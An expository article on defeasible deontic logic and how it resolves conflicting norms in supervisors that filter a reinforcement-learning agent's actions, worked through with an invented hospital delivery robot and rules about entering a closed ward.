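# Defeasible deontic logic for resolving norm conflicts in supervisors of learned policies

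## Learned policies, supervisors and norms that conflict

Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language for reasoning about obligations, prohibitions and permissions when some of them have exceptions. "Deontic" means "having to do with duty", and "defeasible" means that a stronger opposing reason can overturn a conclusion. The textbook examples come largely from statutes and contracts. Since 2021, a group at TU Wien in Vienna, working with the Australian-based logician Guido Governatori, has also used the logic to enforce written rules on software agents that learned their behaviour by trial and error. A separate program, the normative supervisor, works out which norms apply in the agent's current situation and removes the actions that would break them. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions.

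Any realistic set of norms contains conflicts, so a supervisor cannot be a simple filter. The people who write the norms can set priorities only for the conflicts they foresee, and an agent that takes thousands of steps through a changing environment may well reach a situation that none of them considered.

### The policy and its values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Its usual mathematical setting, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of reaching each next state after an action, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. A policy π is a function that picks an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

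The Vienna group mostly used Q-learning. This method keeps an action value, or Q-value, for each state s and action a: an estimate of the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts well afterwards. After every step from s to a new state s′, the learning algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here R is the reward, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For example, suppose a delivery robot is at the door of a hospital ward, and its current Q-value for entering is 8. Entering gives a reward of −1, because it takes time, and leads to a corridor where the best action has a Q-value of 12. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this experience gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there,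 to 8.18. Once training ends, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The number 8.18 combines time saved, parcels delivered and whatever else the designers rewarded, without recording any reason. The designers could add a penalty for entering a closed ward and retrain the robot, which is roughly what much of the earlier work on "ethical" reinforcement learning did. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues object that such penalties do not guarantee the desired behaviour, and that the trained policy provides no explanation of why an action complies. A small change to the norms also means training from scratch.

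Norms are written in terms of alarms, quarantines and escorts, not Q-values, so each state also needs labels that describe it in those terms. A label is an atomic statement, such as "alarm", that the robot's sensors or a simulator mark as true in a state. A labelling function L maps each state s to the set L(s) of labels that hold there.

### Where the supervisor sits

In the 2021 design, the supervisor stands between a trained agent's localization module, which identifies the current state, and its policy.

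1. The localization module sends the supervisor the current state and a list of possible actions.
2. A translator turns the state into facts. Each label in L(s) becomes a fact, and each label missing from L(s) becomes a negated fact, so that a silent alarm bell enters the reasoning as "no alarm". A second translator turns the norm base, the written rules with their rankings, into the notation of the logic.
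3. A theorem prover derives the obligations and prohibitions in force.
4. The supervisor deletes the actions that would violate them and sends the rest to the policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value.

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) defines the modified policy as π_N(s) = argmax Q(s, a), where a ranges only over A_N(s), the set of actions that the supervisor returns. The Q-values do not change. Suppose the robot's Q-values are 8.18 for entering, 5 for waiting and 3 for taking a detour. If the supervisor removes "enter", the robot waits, because waiting has the highest remaining Q-value. Sometimes every available action violates some norm, which Neufeld calls normative deadlock. The supervisor then returns the least bad actions by a criterion that belongs with the filtering algorithms. The supervisor also keeps a log so that people can later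 inspect the state and the norms behind a violation.

The supervisor is deliberately only loosely coupled to the policy. It needs no model of how the environment behaves, and its owners can swap the norm base without changing the policy. Neufeld acknowledges that this design limits the supervisor to blocking actions that break a rule immediately. If a harmless-looking turn leads to a corridor from which every exit breaks a rule, the supervisor will let the robot take the turn.

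The supervisor also depends entirely on the information it receives. The first test bed was Pac-Man, in which the agent moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. There, the supervisor received the agent's position, the ghosts' positions, whether the ghosts were "scared" and thus edible, and the available moves, which was nearly everything that mattered in the game. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) caution that in more complex applications the reasoning can be only as accurate as the agent's own reading of the relevant features.

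### Obligations, prohibitions and two kinds of permission

The basic operator is obligation. O(p) means that p is obligatory, where p may describe an action or a condition. Prohibition uses the same operator, since forbidding p means making its negation obligatory, O(¬p). A violation occurs when O(p) is in force and p is false. Most norms are conditional. For example, "at night, lock the door" yields O(lock) only in states where it is night.

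Permission comes in two forms, which ordinary speech does not distinguish. An action is weakly permitted when no prohibition of it can be derived. It is strongly permitted when a rule expressly allows it, usually as an exception to a prohibition. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a sign at a building site: "No admittance. Authorised personnel only." The foreman's permission to enter is strong because the sign exempts authorised personnel from the ban. His permission to whistle while inside is weak because the sign does not mention whistling.

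The distinction matters for a supervisor because an action has weak permission by default, whether the people who wrote the norms considered it and found it harmless or never thought of it. Governatori and colleagues add that weak permission of p is the failure to derive O(¬p), which is not the same as a proof that O(¬p) is false.

Rules that impose or block obligations are called regulative rules. A norm base also needs constitutive rules, which state that one thing counts as another. In Neufeld's example, a norm base forbids violating patient privacy, and somebody opens file X. The prohibition alone does not cover this event because it mentions privacy, not files. The violation follows only if the norm base also contains the constitutive rule "opening file X counts as violating patient privacy". Constitutive rules thus connect the abstract terms of norms to concrete labels and actions,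 and a supervisor without them would have little to enforce.

### Why standard deontic logic breaks on a conflict

Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system in this field, adds the operator O, for obligation, to propositional logic. Under its axiom D, O(p) implies ¬O(¬p), so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents this "no conflicts" principle as one of the most fundamental dividing lines between deontic systems. A norm base that contains a conflict contradicts the axiom, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

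Dropping D does not fix the problem, because two other principles of the system are enough to cause it. Aggregation combines separate obligations into one, and a rule called RM makes anything that an obligatory statement provably implies obligatory too.

1. Assume O(p) and O(¬p).
2. By aggregation, O(p ∧ ¬p).
3. In propositional logic a contradiction implies anything, so (p ∧ ¬p) → q is a theorem for any q.
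4. By RM, O(p ∧ ¬p) → O(q) is a theorem too.
5. Therefore O(q), whatever q is.

In standard deontic logic, if a hospital's rules require a robot both to enter a ward and to stay out of it, the robot is also obliged to wait, not to wait, and to tip its tray onto the floor. A filter built on this logic would classify every action as both required and forbidden, so a single conflict about entering a ward would make the filter useless for judging anything else the robot does.

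Standard deontic logic is also poorly suited to this purpose because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In one of Neufeld's examples, speeding is forbidden, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, so adding the fact about the child has to cancel the prohibition. One could write the exception into the prohibition ("do not speed unless..."), but then each new exception means rewriting the rule, and the list of exceptions has to be complete from the start. Standard deontic logic also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when another obligation has been violated. For example, a travelling merchant in one of Neufeld's simulated games must avoid dangerous areas, and must negotiate if he ends up in one anyway.

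Logicians have proposed many replacements. Neufeld objects that most of them are expressive but take a great deal of computation to reason in, and that few have a usable theorem prover. A supervisor that must answer before every move needs such a prover.

### From defeasible logic to the first supervisor

Donald Nute set out the underlying system, defeasible logic, in a 1994 handbook chapter. The logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless an opposing rule blocks it. A defeater (⇝) can block an opposite conclusion but cannot establish its own. A superiority relation, written >, determines which of two opposing rules prevails. From 2001 on, Governatori and various co-authors developed the logic further and added deontic operators. The subscript in ⇒_O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is derived as an obligation.

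The language contains only atomic statements, their negations, either of these preceded by O, and rules built from them. It cannot express O(p ∧ ¬p), so step 2 of the derivation above cannot be carried out. When two defeasible rules conflict and neither has priority, the conflict blocks conclusions about the disputed point but does not produce new ones about everything else.

The logic's simplicity also lets a program compute all the conclusions of a set of facts and rules in time proportional to the size of that set. Governatori and colleagues kept this linear bound when they added strong and weak permissions in 2012. According to Neufeld, SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover that Lam and Governatori built for the logic (2009), handles theories with thousands of rules in less than three seconds, and up to 10,000 rules in under 50 megabytes of memory. Three seconds is still slow for an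 agent in motion, so the Vienna group has the supervisor generate constitutive rules for each state as it arises, which proved faster than loading every possible rule in advance.

In 2021 Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Governatori combined the two lines of work. They put SPINdle inside the control loop of an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man, and gave it a norm base that prohibited eating ghosts. This was the only regulative norm, so there was no other to rank it against. The 2022 paper added norm bases with permissions and a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the 2023 thesis added norms in direct conflict.

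### A hospital robot with four rules

The overrides are easier to follow in a small invented example. A delivery robot stands at the door of a closed hospital ward. It can enter, wait or take a detour, and three labels describe the situation: "alarm", "quarantine" and "escort". The hospital's norm base for this door contains four rules.

- **r1:** ⇒_O ¬enter. Do not enter the closed ward. (Nothing stands to the left of the arrow, so the rule applies in every state at this door.)
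- **r2:** alarm ⇒_O enter. On an alarm, enter.
- **r3:** quarantine ⇒_O ¬enter. Under quarantine, do not enter.
- **d1:** escort ⇝_O enter. With a staff escort, entering is allowed.

The superiority relation has one entry, r2 > r1. It resolves the obvious conflict, which arises when there is an alarm in a closed ward. The robot carries emergency supplies, and the closure should not keep them from a patient. Rules r1 and r3 need no ranking because they forbid the same thing. Rule d1 is a defeater because the hospital wanted an escorted robot to be free to enter without being obliged to.

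Each of the three labels may be present or absent, which makes eight kinds of state at this one door. Thirty labels would make more than a billion. The rules are sensible enough for the four states in which at most one label holds, which are the ones their writers had in mind. The writers did not anticipate an alarm during a quarantine, when r2 requires the robot to enter, r3 forbids it, and the norm base does not rank the two rules.

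## How a ranking between rules decides which obligation holds

The hospital wrote r2 > r1 so that the robot could go through the closed ward's door when an alarm sounds. This ranking alone does not establish an obligation, because the outcome also depends on which rules apply in the current state, which of them conflict, and whether a stronger rule defeats each opposing rule.

### Facts, rules and four kinds of conclusion

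The supervisor builds a separate logical theory for each state. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, defines such a theory as a tuple D = ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩ with these parts:

- F is the set of facts that the translator produces from the state's labels. It may also contain obligations that somebody has simply stipulated.
- R_O is the set of regulative rules.
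- R_C is the set of constitutive rules.
- > is the superiority relation, a set of ordered pairs of rules such as r2 > r1.

The norm base supplies everything except F and stays the same from one state to the next. When "alarm" is the only label at the ward door, F is {alarm, ¬quarantine, ¬escort}. When the alarm stops, the supervisor replaces "alarm" with "¬alarm" and starts again.

Each rule has a set of premises to the left of its arrow and one literal to the right, where a literal is an atomic statement or its negation. A premise may itself be an obligation, so one derived obligation can trigger another. Constitutive rules derive facts that the sensors do not report. If the robot can only read the notices on the door, the hospital could write notice →_C quarantine. The supervisor would then have to derive "quarantine" from "notice" before r3 could apply.

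The conclusions of a theory are literals with a tag in front. In the tag, Δ stands for definite proof and ∂ for defeasible proof. A plus sign means that the proof succeeds, and a minus sign means that there is a proof that it cannot succeed. The subscript C marks a factual conclusion and the subscript O an obligation. For obligations, the four tags are:

- +Δ_O p: p is obligatory by stipulation, or follows from the facts through strict rules alone. Opposing rules make no difference to it.
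- −Δ_O p: no such derivation exists. Nobody has stipulated O(p), and every strict rule for p has at least one premise that itself carries a −Δ tag.
- +∂_O p: the obligation to do p survives a comparison with all the opposing rules.
- −∂_O p: the comparison shows that +∂_O p is out of reach.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) paraphrases +∂ as a conclusion that some undefeated rule implies and no fact or conflicting rule refutes.

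In this notation, −∂_O enter means that the robot has no obligation to enter, not that entering is forbidden. A prohibition on entering would be +∂_O ¬enter, and weak permission to enter is −∂_O ¬enter.

A minus tag also needs its own proof, and occasionally there is none. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, gives the example of a theory whose only rule is p ⇒ p. Nothing establishes p, but the attempt to refute it is circular, so neither +∂ p nor −∂ p follows. A norm base with two definitions that depend on each other could have the same problem. Of the sixteen possible combinations of the four tags for a single statement, the paper shows that only six can occur. For example, any statement with +Δ also has +∂, and no statement has both +∂ and −∂.

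### The condition for a defeasible obligation

Almost all of the supervisor's work concerns +∂_O, whose definition uses two terms. A rule is *applicable* when the theory proves all its premises, which means +∂_C a for a plain premise a and +∂_O a for a premise O(a). A rule is *discarded* when at least one premise has the corresponding minus tag.

In Neufeld's version, +∂_O p holds if +Δ_O p holds, or if all of the following are true:

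1. At least one strict or defeasible regulative rule for p is applicable.
2. −Δ_O ¬p holds.
3. For every regulative rule s for ¬p, defeaters included, either s is discarded, or there is an applicable strict or defeasible regulative rule t for p such that t > s.

Neufeld and colleagues read this as an argument in three phases. To prove that p is obligatory, one first puts forward an applicable rule for it. One then lists the counter-arguments, which are all the rules with the opposite conclusion. Finally, one must answer every counter-argument for the proof to succeed. One can either undercut the opposing rule by showing that one of its premises fails, or defeat it with a stronger applicable rule.

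The condition for −∂_O p is the condition for +∂_O p with "some" and "every" exchanged. Leaving definite proofs aside, −∂_O p holds if every strict or defeasible rule for p is discarded, or if some applicable rule for ¬p has no applicable rule for p ranked above it.

Clause 2 prevents defeasible rules from overriding strict ones. Suppose the hospital had written r3 as a strict rule, quarantine →_O ¬enter, and "quarantine" were a fact. Then +Δ_O ¬enter would hold, clause 2 would fail for "enter", and no alarm rule could oblige the robot to enter, whatever the superiority relation contained.

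A strict rule has this protection only if its premises are definite. Antoniou and colleagues point out that a strict rule with defeasible premises behaves exactly like a defeasible rule. In one of their examples, c holds only defeasibly, a strict rule leads from c to d, and a defeasible rule with a true premise leads to ¬d, so the two rules block each other. If the robot inferred "quarantine" from a defeasible rule about closed blinds, an alarm would block even the strict version of r3.

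Versions of the logic differ on which kinds of rule can counter others in clause 3. Governatori and colleagues also allow a defeater to counter an opposing obligation, which Antoniou and colleagues consider counterintuitive.

### The ward door with and without an alarm

The first case is the quiet state, with no alarm, quarantine or escort. We test +∂_O ¬enter, the claim that entering is forbidden. Rule r1 supports this claim and has no premises, so it is applicable. There are no strict rules about entering and no stipulated obligations, so −Δ_O enter holds. Rule r2 and the defeater d1 oppose the claim. "Alarm" is not a fact and no rule concludes it, so −∂_C alarm holds and r2 is discarded. By the same reasoning about "escort", d1 is discarded too. No counter-argument remains, so the robot must stay out.

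Now the alarm sounds, and the claim to test is +∂_O enter.

1. Rule r2 is applicable, because "alarm" is a fact.
2. −Δ_O ¬enter holds, because no strict rule forbids entering.
3. The rules against entering are r1 and r3. Rule r3 is discarded, because there is no quarantine. Rule r1 is applicable, so it needs a stronger opponent, and r2 > r1 supplies one.

So +∂_O enter holds, because r2 both supports entering and defeats r1. The proof of the prohibition fails at clause 3, because r2 is applicable and no rule against entering ranks above it, so −∂_O ¬enter also holds.

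Rule r1 remains in the norm base and is still applicable, but r2 overrides it while the alarm is on. Once the alarm stops, r2 is not applicable in the next theory, so the prohibition holds again without anyone having to restore it.

The superiority relation must include r2 > r1 for an alarm to oblige the robot to enter the ward. Without that entry, the alarm would lift the ban on entering but not require it, and the robot would go in only if its Q-values ranked entering above staying out. Governatori and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. With no ranking between the two rules, entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

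### Winning as a team

Suppose the hospital adds a rule for doctors who need something delivered to a quarantined ward:

- **r4:** quarantine, order ⇒_O enter. Under quarantine, enter if a doctor has ordered it.

It also adds the entry r4 > r3, since the new rule exists to override the quarantine. One day an alarm sounds in a quarantined ward, and a doctor has sent the robot there. All four numbered rules apply. Rules r2 and r4 require the robot to enter, and r1 and r3 forbid it.

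Neither r2 nor r4 alone is enough to make entering obligatory. Rule r2 beats r1, the ordinary closure, but has no ranking against r3, the quarantine, while r4 beats r3 but has no ranking against r1. However, clause 3 requires only that each opposing rule lose to *some* applicable rule on the other side, so r2 and r4 together make entering obligatory. This is called team defeat.

Antoniou and colleagues use the platypus to illustrate how a ranking between rules resolves a conflict. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to classify it as a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, then each reason against is weaker than one of the reasons in favour, so the platypus counts as a mammal.

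If there is no alarm but the quarantine and the doctor's order remain, rule r2 is discarded, which leaves r4 against r1 and r3. r4 still beats r3, but nothing beats r1, so the obligation to enter fails. The prohibition also fails, because r4 is applicable and neither r1 nor r3 ranks above it. The robot is therefore not obliged to enter or to stay out, despite the doctor's order.

The table gives the outcome for every combination of the three labels when there is no escort.

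| Labels that hold | Applicable rules for entering | Applicable rules against | Entering is |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | r1 | forbidden |
| order | none | r1 | forbidden |
| quarantine | none | r1, r3 | forbidden |
| alarm | r2 | r1 | obligatory |
| alarm, order | r2 | r1 | obligatory |
| alarm, quarantine | r2 | r1, r3 | neither |
| quarantine, order | r4 | r1, r3 | neither |
| alarm, quarantine, order | r2, r4 | r1, r3 | obligatory |

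The row for quarantine and order reflects an oversight. The norm base doesn't rank quarantine above routine closure, because rules r1 and r3 agree with each other and nobody had a reason to rank them. A person would assume that ranking and infer that an order strong enough to override a quarantine must also override a routine closure. Adding the entry r4 > r1 fixes the oversight.

Team defeat is a sensible default, but people who write norms should know that it does not add reasons together. Ten applicable prohibitions count for no more than one if each of them loses, however narrowly, to some rule on the other side. A logic that required a single rule to beat every opposing rule would be more cautious, and it would leave the robot without instructions in the last row of the table. The people who wrote the hospital's norms would probably be happy with team defeat's verdict there, but they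 never considered that combination, and the verdict comes from two entries that they wrote for two different situations.

### What the list of pairs can and cannot do

In Governatori and colleagues' definition, the superiority relation is "just a binary relation" over the rules. Each entry ranks one rule above one other, without assigning scores or levels of importance.

An entry r > r′ in the ranking affects a proof only if the two rules have opposite conclusions. Antoniou and colleagues describe priorities as local in this sense. An author who thinks in terms of actions can overlook this condition. "On an alarm, enter" and "if a visitor is in the way, wait" conflict in practice because the robot cannot do both at once. But neither "enter" nor "wait" is the negation of the other, so ranking one rule above the other has no effect until further rules connect the two actions. Neufeld's supervisor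 adds such rules automatically, so that an obligation to take one action forbids all the others.

The relation must also be free of cycles. If the list contained both r2 > r1 and r1 > r2, an alarm would make entering both obligatory and forbidden, since each rule would override the other. Longer cycles are easier to miss. Suppose the infection-control team adds r3 > r2, because quarantine should hold even during an alarm, and the ward manager adds r1 > r4, because a doctor's order should not reopen a closed ward. Together with the two existing entries, this gives r1 > r4 > r3 > r2 > r1. Each entry is defensible, and no two contradict each other directly. But when alarm, quarantine and order are all present, r2 and r4 override the prohibitions r1 and r3, while r1 and r3 override the requirements r4 and r2. Both +∂_O enter and +∂_O ¬enter follow. The guarantee that a theory never yields such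 a pair therefore assumes an acyclic relation, and a program can check the list for cycles before the robot moves. Antoniou and colleagues examined what cyclic theories would add and concluded that banning them is no practical limitation.

The definition does not require the ranking to be transitive. If r beats s and s beats t, the supervisor does not add the pair r > t. In a chain of three opposing rules this is harmless, because the first and third have the same conclusion and never conflict. In a chain of four it can change the result. Suppose the hospital accepts the infection-control team's entry and rejects the ward manager's. The list then contains r4 > r3, r3 > r2 and r2 > r1. Under a transitive reading r4 would also beat r1, which is the entry missing from the case of quarantine plus order. In the logic as defined, r4 and r1 are unranked, so the robot still has no instruction. Authors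 who assume a transitive ranking have to list the implied pairs explicitly.

### Where the rankings come from

Lawyers traditionally use three principles to choose between conflicting norms. A more specific norm prevails over a more general one, a norm from a higher authority over one from a lower authority, and a later norm over an earlier one.

The first principle is the easiest to automate. If the premises of one rule include all the premises of an opposing rule and at least one more, the first rule is more specific. Rule r1 has no premises, so this test yields r2 > r1 and r4 > r1. It also yields r4 > r3, because r4 adds a premise to r3. These are the two entries the hospital wrote and the one it forgot. The test does not rank r2 and r3, because neither an alarm nor a quarantine is a special case of the other.

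The wording of a statute often supplies this kind of ranking. For example, Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence. Governatori and colleagues formalise this as two rules, a general prohibition on credit activities and a permission for licence holders, and rank the permission above the prohibition.

The hospital would have to rank r2 and r3 by authority or date. If the quarantine rule comes from public-health law and the alarm rule from the hospital's own procedures, r3 ranks higher by authority. If the hospital issued its alarm procedure after the quarantine rule, r2 ranks higher by date. The two principles can give opposite rankings, so somebody has to rank the principles too. Lawyers usually put authority first.

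A norm base could record the source and date of each rule and use further rules to derive the ranking, for instance "if r comes from a higher authority than s, then r > s". The theory defined above takes the list of pairs as given, so the derivation has to happen beforehand or in a richer logic where "r beats s" is itself a conclusion that other rules can oppose. Neufeld's general definition of a normative system requires only some conflict-resolution mechanism, which might be an ordering or a function that gives each norm a number. Numbers have the advantage of ranking every pair of rules with different scores and never producing a cycle, but they also settle conflicts that nobody has considered, using scores chosen for other reasons.

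None of these methods lets the strength of a norm vary with the circumstances. Neufeld opens his thesis with Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot must obey orders (the Second Law) and protect itself (the Third Law), in that order of priority. The robot is sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot on Mercury. It is expensive, which strengthens its self-protection, and its orders are poor, which weakens its obedience. The two laws balance, and the robot circles the deposit endlessly. An entry in a superiority relation cannot weaken like this. Anyone who wants a circumstance to matter has to write a separate rule with that circumstance among its premises and rank it against its opponents, as the hospital did with the doctor's order.

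Each such rule adds a comparison with every rule that opposes it, so m rules for an action and n rules against it make m × n pairs. At the ward door, leaving the defeater aside, r2 and r4 each oppose r1 and r3, which makes four pairs. The hospital ranked two of them. The other two, r2 with r3 and r4 with r1, produce the two "neither" rows in the table. With fifty rules on each side there are 2,500 pairs, and adding one more rule to either side adds fifty. Some pairs need no ranking because their premises can never hold together, but someone still has to identify them.

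The number of pairs still grows far more slowly than the number of states, because it depends only on the rules and not on the labels. And if the authors rank every opposing pair about an action without creating a cycle, no combination of labels can leave the defeasible rules about it deadlocked. Because the ranking has no cycles, at least one of the defeasible rules about the action that apply in a given state is outranked by none of the others. Every opposing pair is ranked, so this rule outranks all its applicable opponents, and its side wins.

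The drawback is that one entry in the ranking fixes the outcome for every state in which both rules apply. With r3 > r2, the robot stays out of a quarantined ward during an alarm, whether the alarm is for a cardiac arrest or a faulty refrigerator.

### Why the supervisor can compute the answer quickly

The logic's linear time bound comes from a 2001 proof by Michael Maher, which *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) also cites. The algorithm that Governatori and colleagues built on Maher's for obligations and permissions works by shrinking the theory:

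1. Strike every fact from the premises of the rules, and delete every rule with a premise that contradicts a fact.
2. If no remaining rule supports a conclusion, record it as refuted, and delete the rules that need it as a premise.
3. If a rule has no premises left, mark all the opposing rules that it beats. Once every rule against its conclusion has a mark, record the conclusion as proved and simplify the remaining rules accordingly.
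4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a whole pass changes nothing.

In the state with an alarm, a quarantine and an order, step 1 deletes d1 because there is no escort, and removes the premises from r2, r3 and r4. In step 3, r2 marks r1 and r4 marks r3. Both prohibitions are now marked, so the program records that entering is obligatory. The program needs nothing extra to handle team defeat, because it does not matter which rule marked which prohibition.

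The procedure is fast because it never has to backtrack. Antoniou and colleagues explain that a rule that looks applicable early in a proof cannot turn out to be inapplicable later, as it can in some other logics with exceptions. A minus tag on a premise is a proven result about the whole theory, and later steps do not revise it, so the program can delete a rule or a premise for good.

"Linear" refers to the size of the theory, which Neufeld and colleagues measure as the number of rules plus the number of times a literal occurs in them. The five rules at the ward door contain ten literal occurrences, so the size is 15. A program also has to read the superiority relation, which can be much longer than the list of rules. If a conflict has fifty rules on each side, there are 100 rules, but the relation can have up to 2,500 entries.

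Early implementations exploited this efficiency. Antoniou and colleagues mention Deimos, which answers individual queries over hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules, and Delores, which computes all the conclusions of a theory. Delores first rewrites the theory into a simpler form without priorities.

### Compiling the ranking away

The main result of Antoniou and colleagues' paper is that every theory with an acyclic superiority relation has an equivalent theory without superiority or defeaters. One could find it by working out all the conclusions first and then writing rules that produce them, but this is useless in practice because the answer is already known by then. The paper therefore gives transformations that work directly on the rules.

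To handle superiority, we turn "some stronger rule overrides r" into a statement inside the theory, using a new atom inf(r) that means "r is inferior to an applicable opponent". A simplified version for r1, r2 and r2 > r1, without the deontic subscripts, has five rules.

- ⇒ ¬inf(r1)
- ¬inf(r1) ⇒ ¬enter
- alarm ⇒ ¬inf(r2)
- ¬inf(r2) ⇒ enter
- ¬inf(r2) ⇒ inf(r1)

The first two rules replace r1, the next two replace r2, and the last replaces the entry r2 > r1. Without an alarm, the third rule is discarded, and so are the two that depend on it. ¬inf(r1) then holds because nothing opposes it, and the robot must not enter. With an alarm, ¬inf(r2) holds, so the last rule supports inf(r1) while the first supports ¬inf(r1). These two rules are unranked, so neither conclusion follows, and the second rule is discarded because it needs ¬inf(r1) as a premise. Nothing then opposes "enter", which follows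 from the fourth rule. The compiled theory thus reproduces the priority of r2 over r1 by creating a conflict that blocks the second rule's premise.

The full transformation uses two auxiliary atoms for each rule because of defeaters. In the paper's example, birds fly, penguins do not, and genetically altered penguins might, where the last rule is a defeater that outranks the second. The defeater should block "penguins do not fly" without reviving "birds fly". With only one auxiliary atom per rule, "birds fly" would be revived. Each defeasible rule therefore becomes four rules and each ranking entry becomes two, so r1, r2 and their single ranking entry become ten rules.

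Another transformation removes defeaters by splitting each atom p into p⁺, used to establish p, and p⁻, used to establish ¬p. Any derivation of a prohibition on entering must then go through enter⁻, and the defeater d1 becomes the ordinary rule escort ⇒ ¬enter⁻. This rule can block the derivation at enter⁻, but it can't establish "enter" because no rule leads there from ¬enter⁻.

Superiority and defeaters therefore add nothing to what the logic can express, but they make a norm base far easier to write and change. Antoniou and colleagues make the ease of change precise using modular transformations, which can be applied to part of a theory without changing the rest or what the whole theory implies. They prove that no modular transformation can eliminate superiority in general. The proof uses two rules, ⇒ p and ⇒ ¬p, and an entry that ranks the first above the second. If only the entry is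 translated, both rules stay as they are. However the entry is translated, the rule for ¬p is still applicable and nothing outranks it, so p no longer follows.

Their own transformation is modular under two conditions. The theory must already be in a normal form that separates strict from defeasible reasoning, and its parts must be "distinct", meaning that no part's ranking mentions a rule from another. Two hospital departments could compile their rulebooks separately as long as neither ranked its rules against the other's. An entry such as r3 > r2, which ranks a rule from infection control against one from the emergency department, breaks the second condition. The hospital could not translate that entry and leave the norm base's rules in their original form. After the full translation, anyone who examined the supervisor's log would find stalemates between auxiliary atoms instead of the single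 line r3 > r2.

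## Defeaters, exceptions and explicit permissions

None of the worked cases so far included an escort, so the defeater d1 has had no effect yet. The hospital added it so that the ban on entering the closed ward does not apply when a member of staff escorts the robot. There are at least two other ways to write this exception. All three let an escorted robot in, but they have different side effects.

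### Three ways to write "unless escorted"

One way to encode the exception is to put it inside the prohibition, so that r1 becomes ¬escort ⇒_O ¬enter. When the robot has an escort, the premise fails and the supervisor discards the rule. No obligation about entering then follows, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted.

This version applies only if the supervisor can prove that there is no escort. The translator supplies that proof for labels, but not for concepts that the norm base defines. Suppose the robot can only detect staff badges, and the hospital writes badge →_C escort. Without a badge, the supervisor can prove neither "escort" nor "¬escort", so the prohibition doesn't apply and an unescorted robot may enter. The hospital would have to add a default such as ⇒_C ¬escort. The original r1 avoids this problem because it forbids entering unless something blocks the prohibition.

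The second way keeps r1 and adds a stronger opposing rule:

- **r5:** escort ⇒_O enter, with r5 > r1.

With an escort, the robot is now obliged to enter, so it violates a norm if it waits at the door. Governatori and colleagues make this objection with the example of a norm that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception is an obligation rule that outranks the ban, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn.

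Leaving out r5 > r1 helps only in part. The two rules then block each other, so the robot is free to choose. But if the hospital later limits the closure to the night, with night ⇒_O ¬enter, nothing opposes r5 during the day, and a robot that happens to have an escort must enter the ward.

The third way is the defeater, d1: escort ⇝_O enter. It blocks the prohibition but cannot create an obligation, whether the ward is open or closed. Governatori and colleagues use a defeater to make an exception for emergencies to a ban on driving at weekends when air pollution is high. A defeater can also lift a positive duty. In another of their examples, it can release premium customers who place special orders from the duty to pay within seven days, without forbidding them to pay on time.

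### Why a defeater needs no ranking

Clause 3 of the proof condition counts defeaters among the opposing rules that must be inapplicable or outranked before a prohibition can be proved. When the robot has an escort, d1 applies and no rule that prohibits entering outranks it, so the proof of +∂_O ¬enter fails. Adding d1 > r1 would not change this result, because d1 blocks the proof without having to outrank r1.

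The robot is not obliged to enter either, since r2 does not apply without an alarm.

A defeater cannot lift a strict prohibition with definite premises, because opposing rules cannot block a definite proof. If the hospital had written r1 as the strict rule →_O ¬enter, an escort would not lift the prohibition. Neufeld and colleagues give an abstract pair of rules in which a defeater lifts a defeasible prohibition but would not lift a strict one.

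A defeasible prohibition can also survive a defeater, provided that some applicable strict or defeasible rule against entering ranks above it.

### Further exceptions, and exceptions to them

Suppose the hospital decides that robots with a cleaning pass may also enter. If the exceptions are inside the prohibition, someone has to rewrite it as ¬escort, ¬pass ⇒_O ¬enter. With opposing rules, the hospital adds pass ⇒_O enter and ranks it above r1, which again obliges the robot to enter. With defeaters, it adds one line and leaves everything else alone:

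- **d2:** pass ⇝_O enter.

Now suppose that a trainee's escort should not count. Let "trainee" mean that the robot's escort is a trainee. In the version with negated conditions, the premises of a rule must all hold together, so a single rule can't forbid entering when there is no escort *or* when the escort is a trainee. The hospital needs two prohibitions, and the exception for cleaning passes has to go into both. With defeaters, it adds one rule and one ranking:

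- **r6:** trainee ⇒_O ¬enter, with r6 > d1.

A robot with a trainee must stay out, because r6 supports the prohibition and outranks d1. If the robot also has a cleaning pass, d2 applies and no rule outranks it, so the robot may enter.

The exception to the exception has to be a strict or defeasible rule, because only those can counter a defeater. If the hospital instead added a second defeater, trainee ⇝_O ¬enter, and ranked it above d1, d1 would still block r1. Neufeld and colleagues explain the restriction by reading these defeaters as permissions. Permission to enter and permission to stay out do not conflict, so neither removes the other.

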